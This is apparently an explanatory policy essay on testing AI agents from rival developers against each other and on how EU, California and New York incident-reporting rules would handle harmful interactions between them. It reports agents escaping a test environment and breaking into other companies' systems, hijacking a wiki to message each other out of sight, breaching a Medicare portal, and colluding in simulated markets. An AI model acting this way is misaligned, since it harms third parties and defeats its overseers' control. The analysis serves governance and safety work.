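Anthropic published its results for OpenAI's models too. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including requests about drug synthesis and biological weapons. So each company let its main rival publish unflattering findings about its models.

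Each of these tests gave a single model a set of prompts or a simulated situation. No Claude agent dealt with a GPT agent, so the exchange could not have found an interaction effect. The comparisons between models were also rough, because OpenAI took some of its prompts from people who had found them by attacking particular models, then replayed the same prompts to the others. OpenAI warned that these prompts might miss weaknesses in the other models.

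Relaxing the safeguards also makes less sense for interaction testing. Relaxed safeguards help show what a model is inclined to do, but customers will deal with the agent with its filters on, and a filter might stop a forged refund request before the other agent sees it. At least some runs should use the normal safeguards.

OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought standard tools would make another round easier. The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. The results also became outdated quickly, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, before the report came out.

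A developer can test rivals' public models without a formal exchange. Anthropic and the Thinking Machines Lab did this in a study led by members of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. But the study compared the models' separate answers and did not test how they work or bargain with one another.

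### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which large AI developers cooperate on safety and security. Its executive director lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). xAI and Moonshot, whose models played in the vending-machine games, are not on the list.

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model. The third is capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

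Accidental harm between agents fits badly into these categories. A shop's agent that grants forbidden refunds to one rival's agent might count as a vulnerability, which the Forum defines broadly enough to include weaknesses in a model's intended functions. A cartel is harder to place because nobody has attacked the agents and each is doing what its deployer asked. The agreement also covers only what members already know, so it cannot help with a combination of models that none of them has tried.

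The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The commenter also thinks private sharing may be easier to arrange than publication because it carries less risk of bad press. That seems plausible, but private sharing would leave deployers and customers uninformed.

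### Government institutes and outside evaluators

Government AI institutes have run joint tests of agents, but these tests did not have agents from different developers interact with each other. In July 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, published its third joint testing exercise and its first on agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently across languages and laboratories.

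Outsiders often cannot find out which models an institute has tested. In January 2026, a British legislator asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had received the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that the government gives no running commentary on such tests. Developers can also stop giving an institute access to their models. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

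METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closest to having several developers' unreleased models at once. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models in 2026 and read their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR published. METR was studying whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them, so it didn't need to test different companies' agents together. Still, the project shows that four competitors were willing to give the same outside organization access to their internal models.

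METR also examines individual models before release. It lists a summary for GPT-5.6 Sol dated 26 June 2026 and one for Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September. GPT-5.6 Sol was public by the second date, so testing the two models together would have needed only Anthropic's permission.

### Trade secrets and security

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

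Giving an outside evaluator access to unreleased models moves some of the security problem to the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An organisation with keys to four companies' unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

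Losing an API key is much less dangerous than losing the weights, though. The developer can cancel a stolen key and limit how many messages it allows, but cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days to check Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Temporary access like this would be enough for many interaction tests. Testing a new version against 60 counterparties would take 18,000 short runs, or 1,800 a day over ten days.

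Companies could also use "trade secret" as an excuse to hide bad results. An outsider who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document can check for this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought the four intellectual property labels were appropriate, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property.

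### Fear that rivals will train on the outputs

A developer can improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

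American companies are wary of each other as well. On 1 August 2025, weeks before the results of their exchange came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool while testing GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for benchmarking and safety work, as is normal in the industry. The Decoder notes that Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. According to Briefly, both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the exchange.

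The practical difficulty is that a competitor can use the messages from a safety test for its own research. But an interaction test gives the other developer very little text. If an agent sends ten messages of 150 words in each refund dispute, 300 runs give the other side 450,000 words, about as much as five novels. A rival that wants to train its own model on a public model's outputs can buy far more text than that, at least until the developer notices. A simulated year of running a vending business produces much more text, but most of it is presumably the agent's reasoning and its dealings with suppliers, which rival agents never see.

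A model's reasoning is probably more valuable to a competitor than its messages, but it is also useful to testers. Andon Labs could tell that Opus 5.5 had considered collusion and rejected it only by reading the logs. Without the reasoning, a tester could still count the cartels but would struggle to tell whether a model had rejected collusion or never considered it. A sensible compromise would be to let an outside evaluator read the reasoning and give the rival developer only the messages its own agent received.

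Some Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. An American company can test its agent with those models on its own computers without sending the Chinese developer anything.

An article called *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share their methods for detecting distillation. The methods are proprietary, but the companies shared them because all three lose when others copy their models this way. They do not always have a common interest in sharing interaction failures, since a test may show that one company's agent exploits another's.

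### Competition law

Competitors who share plans risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

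For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed one but said they would welcome guidance from regulators. This suggests they think that existing law allows some safety work but that companies cannot easily tell where the limits are.

The subscribers' lawsuit objects to an alleged agreement to slow development, and companies can run an interaction test without coming close to such an agreement. Two companies that measure how often their agents forge refunds have agreed only to run a test, and OpenAI and Anthropic carried out their 2025 exchange without any exemption. The risk would grow if the companies then decided together to delay a launch, or if the test scenario contained real prices and customer lists. They can avoid both by using invented products and deciding separately how to respond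 to the results. A neutral tester could also send each company only the results for its own agent, as trading venues do, though each company would inevitably learn something about the other's agent from the rate for the pair.

### Liability

The law can make it look safer for a developer not to test its agent with a rival's, especially when the developer thinks the rival's agent is mostly to blame for any harm. For example, a developer might learn in March that its agent forges refunds in 10% of runs with a rival's agent, and release it unchanged in April. A shop that loses money in May could demand the test report and argue that the developer knew about the problem. If the developer had never run the test, no such report would exist.

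Little public evidence shows how often fear of liability has stopped a test. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information. This is consistent with that fear but doesn't show that liability in particular is the obstacle.

Ignorance also protects a company less than it seems to. A court could fault a developer for skipping a cheap and obvious test, and outsiders such as Andon Labs may publish the fault on launch day anyway. The developer in the example would be better off if it had fixed the fault in March and kept the report as proof. Some protection may still be worth offering for faults that a company finds, discloses and fixes, but it should not extend to a company that finds a fault and releases the agent anyway.

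### Users' privacy

Real conversations contain names, addresses, medical questions and payment details, so developers have good reason not to give them to competitors. These conversations are also useful for testing. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain that prompts written for a test can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that models can recognise them as tests. In their research at OpenAI, they examine whether public chat data could be used in place of the private records that outsiders cannot see.

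Most interaction tests don't need real user records, because testers can invent the customers, shops and refunds involved. The exception is replaying a real incident to find its cause. A deployer could replace the names and account numbers before sharing the incident log, but should first run the altered version to check that the harm still occurs. Some details will be hard to disguise. If an agent misbehaved because of something unusual in a customer's medical history, the problem might not recur once that history is changed.

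### What METR saw at Anthropic and what readers could check

In autumn 2026 METR looked at whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The review is a good test of how much the public learns when an outsider sees the evidence and the company decides what to publish, though it did not concern interactions between agents.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

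METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

| Question | What METR could publish | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | A benchmark estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
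| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | A guess of about 80%, marked as very uncertain | Figures for each stage of training |
| What might slow progress down? | General conclusions | Details of the bottlenecks and forecasts |
| How does Anthropic divide computing power between safety and capabilities? | That Anthropic dropped this check midway | Any result |

Readers could see that the benchmark estimate was fragile, since it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. But they could not judge whether the hidden evidence justified settling on two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. He reads the published figures as the part of the case that METR was allowed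 to make.

Secrecy had already affected an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it estimated just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was not false, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

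Even so, the arrangement was better than an ordinary confidential audit. METR took no payment, controlled its own conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers knew roughly what was missing. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. Readers still had to trust METR, which acknowledges that it could lose access to companies by criticising their redactions.

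Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in September that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, so others need to see the evidence as well as the conclusion. The same objection applies to interaction testing, where the choice of baseline can change even the sign of an effect. If an evaluator published only "no significant interaction", readers would have to trust its choice of baseline.

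Interaction tests, however, are much easier to check afterwards. Once two models are public, anyone with the money can rerun a test between them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its training runs. Thirty vending-machine games between GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 would cost about $17,400. The evaluator would have to publish the scenario, the settings and the raw harm rates, none of which would help a competitor train a better model.

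### How far the tests overlap with the secrets

An interaction tester needs to run the agent, know which version it is, and keep logs of the test. Companies most want to protect their model weights, training data and users' records.

| What the test needs | Does it expose the weights? | Does it expose the training data? | Does it expose user records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to run the agent | No, if the agent stays on its developer's servers | No | No |
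| Version identity | No, a fixed label is enough | No | No |
| Logs of the test | No | No, but a rival could train on them | Only if the test replays a real incident |

A developer could change the model behind the version label without telling anyone. To prevent disputes, the developer could record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights do but cannot be used to reconstruct them. An auditor inside the company could later confirm that the model on sale has the same hash. The deployer could also record a hash of its instructions and tools, which may be its own trade secrets, and keep the originals on its own servers, since the other agent needs to see only the messages.

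Companies also want to keep their upcoming releases secret. If two developers tested their unreleased models together, each would learn that the other's launch was near and roughly how capable the new model was. But two models cannot interact in the market until both are on sale, so whichever developer launches second can test its new model against the other's public one before launch. If both companies released models as often as Anthropic did in 2026 and their launches alternated evenly, the second would have about 26 days to run these tests. Either company would have to show an unreleased model to the other, or to a trusted host, only if the two launches nearly coincided.

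## What current disclosure laws would reveal about harmful interactions

AI developers can choose whether to test their agents with a rival's, but in some places they must report serious incidents after a model causes harm. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had such a rule for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since adopted one in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's rule, in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), takes effect on 1 January 2027. All these rules were written mainly with one developer's model in mind, so they are hard to apply to incidents that happen only when two developers' agents interact.

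### Two booking agents and a trucking company

Suppose a food manufacturer and a supermarket chain each use an AI agent to book trucks from the same trucking company. The manufacturer's agent runs on developer A's model and the supermarket's on developer B's. Both have instructions to book extra trucks when trucks look scarce, and the trucking company lets customers cancel for free until the day before.

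In a busy month, each agent takes the other's bookings as a sign of scarcity and books more. The trucking company turns away other customers and hires extra drivers. Then both agents cancel, and the company loses $40 million.

Neither agent broke its instructions or the trucking company's terms, and testing either one alone would have revealed nothing wrong. The trucking company knows what it lost but sees only bookings, so it can't tell which models made them. Assume the company operates in the EU, California and New York, and that both models are powerful enough for all three laws to cover them.

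### What the EU would require

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, *Article 73* (European Union, 2024), applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. They must report an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened as soon as they establish a likely link between their system and the harm, and within 15 days at most. Booking trucks is probably not a high-risk use. Even if it were, neither company could easily establish the link from its own half of the records. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make a similar complaint about the European Commission's guidelines for this duty in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*.

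The second duty, in Article 55, is more relevant. It covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which here means A and B but not the manufacturer or the supermarket. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The reporting deadlines are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

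The code covers harm that a model caused "directly or indirectly", so A could not avoid reporting just by blaming B. It is much less clear whether the loss is serious enough, or of the right kind, to require a report. The code includes serious harm to property but doesn't specify whether lost revenue is property. In the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, one factor is how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). But the European Commission (2025) states that this guidance does not cover reports on general-purpose models. Given this uncertainty, both developers could decide in good faith that they had nothing to report.

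If they did report, each developer would have 15 days from learning that its model was involved. The first report must give the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events and the developer's response. A root cause analysis can follow up to 60 days after the developer has dealt with the incident. The code requires each developer to identify the model involved, but doesn't separately require it to identify the other agent's model or version.

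The AI Office would still have a good chance of connecting the two reports, because both would name the trucking company and the same dates. No company in the story would see both reports. The public would not see them either, since reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

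All this depends on the developers finding out. Under the code, they should watch news reports and incident databases, and tell customers and other outsiders how to report problems. This would not help much if the trucking company thought it simply had two unreliable customers.

### What California and New York would require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Two of the four kinds of incident involve death or injury, one after unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other after a loss of control. The third is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The fourth is harm from a "catastrophic risk", the only kind that could cover a purely financial loss.

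A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The trucking company's loss is 4% of the $1 billion threshold. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction; without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Neither booking agent did any of these, so the incident would not qualify however large the loss.

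New York's law will probably give the same result as California's. The state amended the RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act covers the same four kinds of incident but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting them, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, sets out what a report must contain.

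| | EU (Article 55 and the code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| To whom | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How soon | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
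| What the report contains | Dates, victim, chain of events, the model, the response | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether the developer was using the model internally | Same as California |
| Is there a field for the other agent's model? | No | No | No |
| What becomes public | No incident reports | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Yearly report |
| Does it cover the $40 million loss? | Unclear | No | Probably not |

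California also exempts the reports from its public records law. Even if the trucking incident qualified, the state's yearly summary would not name the two products, so another trucking company could not use it to avoid the same pair.

### How the answer changes with the harm

The outcome depends heavily on what the bookings led to. The agents behave as before in each row below unless the row describes a change.

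| Change to the incident | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million of medicines spoil because no trucks are free | Probably, within 15 days | No |
| A patient dies because medicine arrives late | Yes, within 10 days | No, unless someone had lost control of a model |
| A power grid suffers serious and irreversible disruption | Yes, within 2 days | No |
| The trucking company loses $1.2 billion | Still unclear | No |
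| It loses $1.2 billion because one agent, without oversight, gets trucks by fraud | Still unclear | Probably, within 15 days |

The EU code covers more of these cases because it classifies them by the harm that results. California's definition also depends on what the model did, which suits a rogue model but not two agents that each follow reasonable instructions. The simulated cartels in Vending-Bench Arena would fall outside that definition because price-fixing, though illegal, is not on its list of crimes, and overcharging for water is unlikely to reach the $1 billion threshold.

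### Whether developers must look for interactions before release

The EU code comes closest to requiring this. Developers who sign it must consider a list of possible sources of risk when they decide which risks to assess. The list includes a tendency to collude with other AI systems, miscoordination or conflict with them, and interactions with them in general. The code also suggests, as a possible safety measure, tools that let agents identify one another's models.

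But harmful interactions are not among the four risks that every signatory has to assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories have to assess any other risk only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely. The trucking incident would probably fail the first condition, because two much simpler programs could get into the same spiral.

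Signatories can also choose their own test methods, so a developer could discuss collusion in its written scenarios and still test only its own model.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, and to report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not specifically require them to assess interactions with other AI systems. It mentions other software mainly to exclude harm to which the model "did not materially contribute". That exclusion would not protect A or B, because the spiral depended on both agents' bookings, but they would not need it because the loss is not catastrophic.

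### How disclosure has worked in practice

Most of the incidents that tested these rules in 2026 came from OpenAI, which handled them in different ways. In July, its models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required this report but may not require one for future incidents.

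The second case involved many interacting agents, although all of them were OpenAI's. They took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when it had received it, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI did not report it in time, but outsiders can't check because the report and its date are secret.

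OpenAI filed no formal report on a third case, from May, in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers disclosed the case in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. By then, the Commission had warned developers that reports were "not just a tick-box" (Euronews, 2026).

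A breach in Australia shows what can happen when the victim is outside these reporting systems. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the report goes to European authorities. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but makes no provision for warning a foreign victim.

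OpenAI has since begun to publish more than the law requires. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). This helps with behaviour that causes no measurable harm, which the EU code hardly covers. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so nobody outside the company can tell how many others there were.

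In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Since August it has had stronger powers and can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts disagree about how those powers apply to a model still in testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also describes lawyers contesting the Act's reach. That dispute matters for interaction testing because a test of an unreleased agent could go wrong and affect a real company.

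The trucking incident would be harder to report than any of these cases, because A and B would each have to recognise that they had contributed to a loss that looks like ordinary business in their own logs.

### Proposals in Congress and from Britain

Several proposals could widen these duties, but none is in force. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three in the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

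None of those powers deals specifically with interactions between models, but two of the proposals could help regulators examine them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and a regulator could ask for the results of tests with other developers' agents before approving it. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If the same regulator had staff at both A and B, it could more easily arrange a joint test, if the final law allowed one.

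The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might allow the trucking company to sue them. A court would still have to decide whether bookings that followed the agents' instructions were unintended, and how to divide the loss between A and B. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for countries to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover independent checks, human oversight, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Australia could have learned of the Medicare breach sooner if there had been an international duty to disclose. Whether such a duty would help with the trucking incident would depend on how countries defined an incident.

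### The case against broader duties

The simplest objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could use. Suppose AI agents make a billion purchases a year and one in 10,000 causes somebody a loss. A duty to report every loss would produce 100,000 reports a year. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. If all 100 did nothing but read these reports, each would have to read four or five every working day.

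The number of reports regulators could receive is a good argument for requiring them only above a minimum size of loss. The EU code also lets developers combine similar incidents in one report, which would reduce the number further. Regulators could look for statistical patterns, as drug regulators do, without reading every report closely, but they would need far better data on which agents interacted. At present they seem to receive too few reports, since outsiders discovered the RubyGems case before the AI Office had any formal report of it.

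Reports also cost money to write, and vague rules raise the cost because companies have to pay lawyers to work out what counts. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and obtained amendments. The same objection applies to the EU's undefined "serious harm to property". A clearer definition would answer this objection without narrowing the duty. Once a developer has to write a report, adding the other agent's product and version, if known, would cost very little.

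A more serious worry is that reports could teach attackers how to exploit an agent. If a report described which messages made a shop's agent grant forbidden refunds, thieves could copy them. California's lawmakers cited this kind of danger as a reason to keep reports confidential. The danger justifies withholding the messages, at least until the developer has fixed the fault, but it is a weaker reason for never telling the public that two products together caused losses. The EU code takes a similar approach to independent evaluators' findings, allowing a developer to delay publication, but normally by no more than 30 business days.

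Small developers have fewer people to handle compliance, so SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's limit is lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The code's lead drafters had planned for 5 to 15 companies and warned that the limit could soon cover hundreds of models. Size limits make sense for catastrophic risks that only the most powerful models pose, but they work less well for interactions, because a small developer's agent can be one of the two involved in a harmful interaction. If B were too small for the law to cover, regulators would receive at most A's account of the trucking incident.

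Developers that publish their models' weights have the best case for an exemption. They can't see what happens on other people's computers, and they can't recall a copy that someone has downloaded and modified. Hochul's signing memo for the original RAISE Act allowed a developer to explain the limits of what it knew about an incident if an unrelated company had modified the model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The EU code likewise asks for information only to the best of the developer's knowledge.

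These allowances are fair to the developer, but they leave the regulator with a report that contains almost no information. Although the company that runs the modified model has the logs, none of the three laws would clearly require the manufacturer or the supermarket in the trucking incident to report anything.

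## A testing and disclosure regime for AI agents

In August 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a report by Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on agents that interact across company boundaries. The researchers divide deployments into three settings by how much authority the agents' owners share, because this determines who can test the agents together.

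| Setting | Example | Basis for trusting the other agent | Who can test the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation in charge | A company's internal help-desk agents | The organisation chose it | That organisation |
| Several organisations under shared rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | The shared rules | The members together |
| No common authority | A shopping agent that meets an unknown agent on the web | Outside verification, if there is any | Nobody |

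A company can move into a riskier setting without noticing. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company controls only one of the two agents in the exchange.

### The joint evaluation gap

No member of a shared marketplace can test all the agents together, because each member can run its own agent but can't inspect its rivals' agents or copy them into a test environment. Gradient Institute calls this the joint evaluation gap and suggests three remedies. The marketplace's rules could require every member to take part in joint tests. The members could set up a shared test environment that resembles the real market and gives all of them the results. A company without such an environment could simulate plausible counterparties, for example with copies of its own agent. The institute considers simulated counterparties less reliable, because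 they depend on the company's guesses about how other agents work.

The report makes no policy recommendations. A legal duty based on these remedies would still have to specify which agents it covers, how many runs are enough and what happens to an agent that fails. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* calls for certifying agents before deployment and reporting incidents across the industry, but gives no numbers. Other researchers have tried secret counterparties and sealed tests. The panel size, cut-offs, disclosure form and penalties below are inferences from this work and from the record of drug, software and financial testing. They are starting points, and some of the numbers may prove wrong.

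### Which agents the duty covers

RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, points out that one model can power many products with different risks. An interaction test should therefore apply to the finished agent. The duty to test could cover any agent that can spend money, make commitments or change shared records, and that interacts with other organisations' agents more than 100,000 times a year.

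This would include many companies with little experience of formal testing. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. Asking each of these companies for tens of thousands of test runs would be unreasonable. Instead, the company that sells a standard agent could run the full test, and a shop that kept within the tested settings could rely on the result.

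Nobody can be sure before launch how often an agent will interact with other agents. The seller could rely on its own forecast, and the duty would apply later if the actual number of interactions passed the limit.

### A reference panel with secret members

A reference panel is a fixed set of counterparties that every new agent must be tested against. A panel of eight could have five public members: agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini, one built on an open-weight model such as Kimi, and an older version that many people still use. The other three would be secret, so developers could not train their agents to behave well only with the panel.

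The idea of testing agents among strangers comes from research on cooperation. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) tests agents in simulated environments whose rules they know, alongside some agents they have never met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied this method to language models. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small Google model. The teams could practise on public scenarios, such as merchants haggling over prices or workers deciding whether to strike. The organisers then scored the agents on 14 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar co-players.

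Several entrants reported markedly higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to the public scenarios. But the organisers had also put uncooperative co-players into some of the hidden scenarios, which may have made those scenarios harder. A panel could avoid this ambiguity by matching its secret members to its public ones. Before using a secret member, the host would test it with agents already on sale and check that it caused about as much trouble as the public members.

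A developer would find it hard to fix a fault that arises with a secret member, so the host could show it the messages its agent sent and received in the failed runs. These are often enough to find the fault. Each disclosure would reveal something about the secret member, so the host would have to replace secret members regularly, perhaps every six months, and could publish the old ones.

The contest also varied which agents were in the majority. Sometimes a single entrant joined a group of unfamiliar agents, and sometimes copies of the entrant outnumbered them. A panel test should include both cases, because a new agent starts out among unfamiliar agents, but if it becomes popular it will mostly interact with copies of itself.

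### Scenarios chosen by mechanism

Drug companies use index drugs to represent a mechanism, and testers could choose scenarios in the same way. Gradient Institute sorts failures into four types. Three scenarios for each would make 12:

| Type of failure | Possible scenarios |
|---|---|
| Miscoordination | A booking request lacks key details; two agents define "delivery" differently; a buyer's spending limit falls in the middle of a deal |
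| Spread of errors or data | An agent refers to a file that doesn't exist; an invoice contains a mistake; one agent asks for another customer's details |
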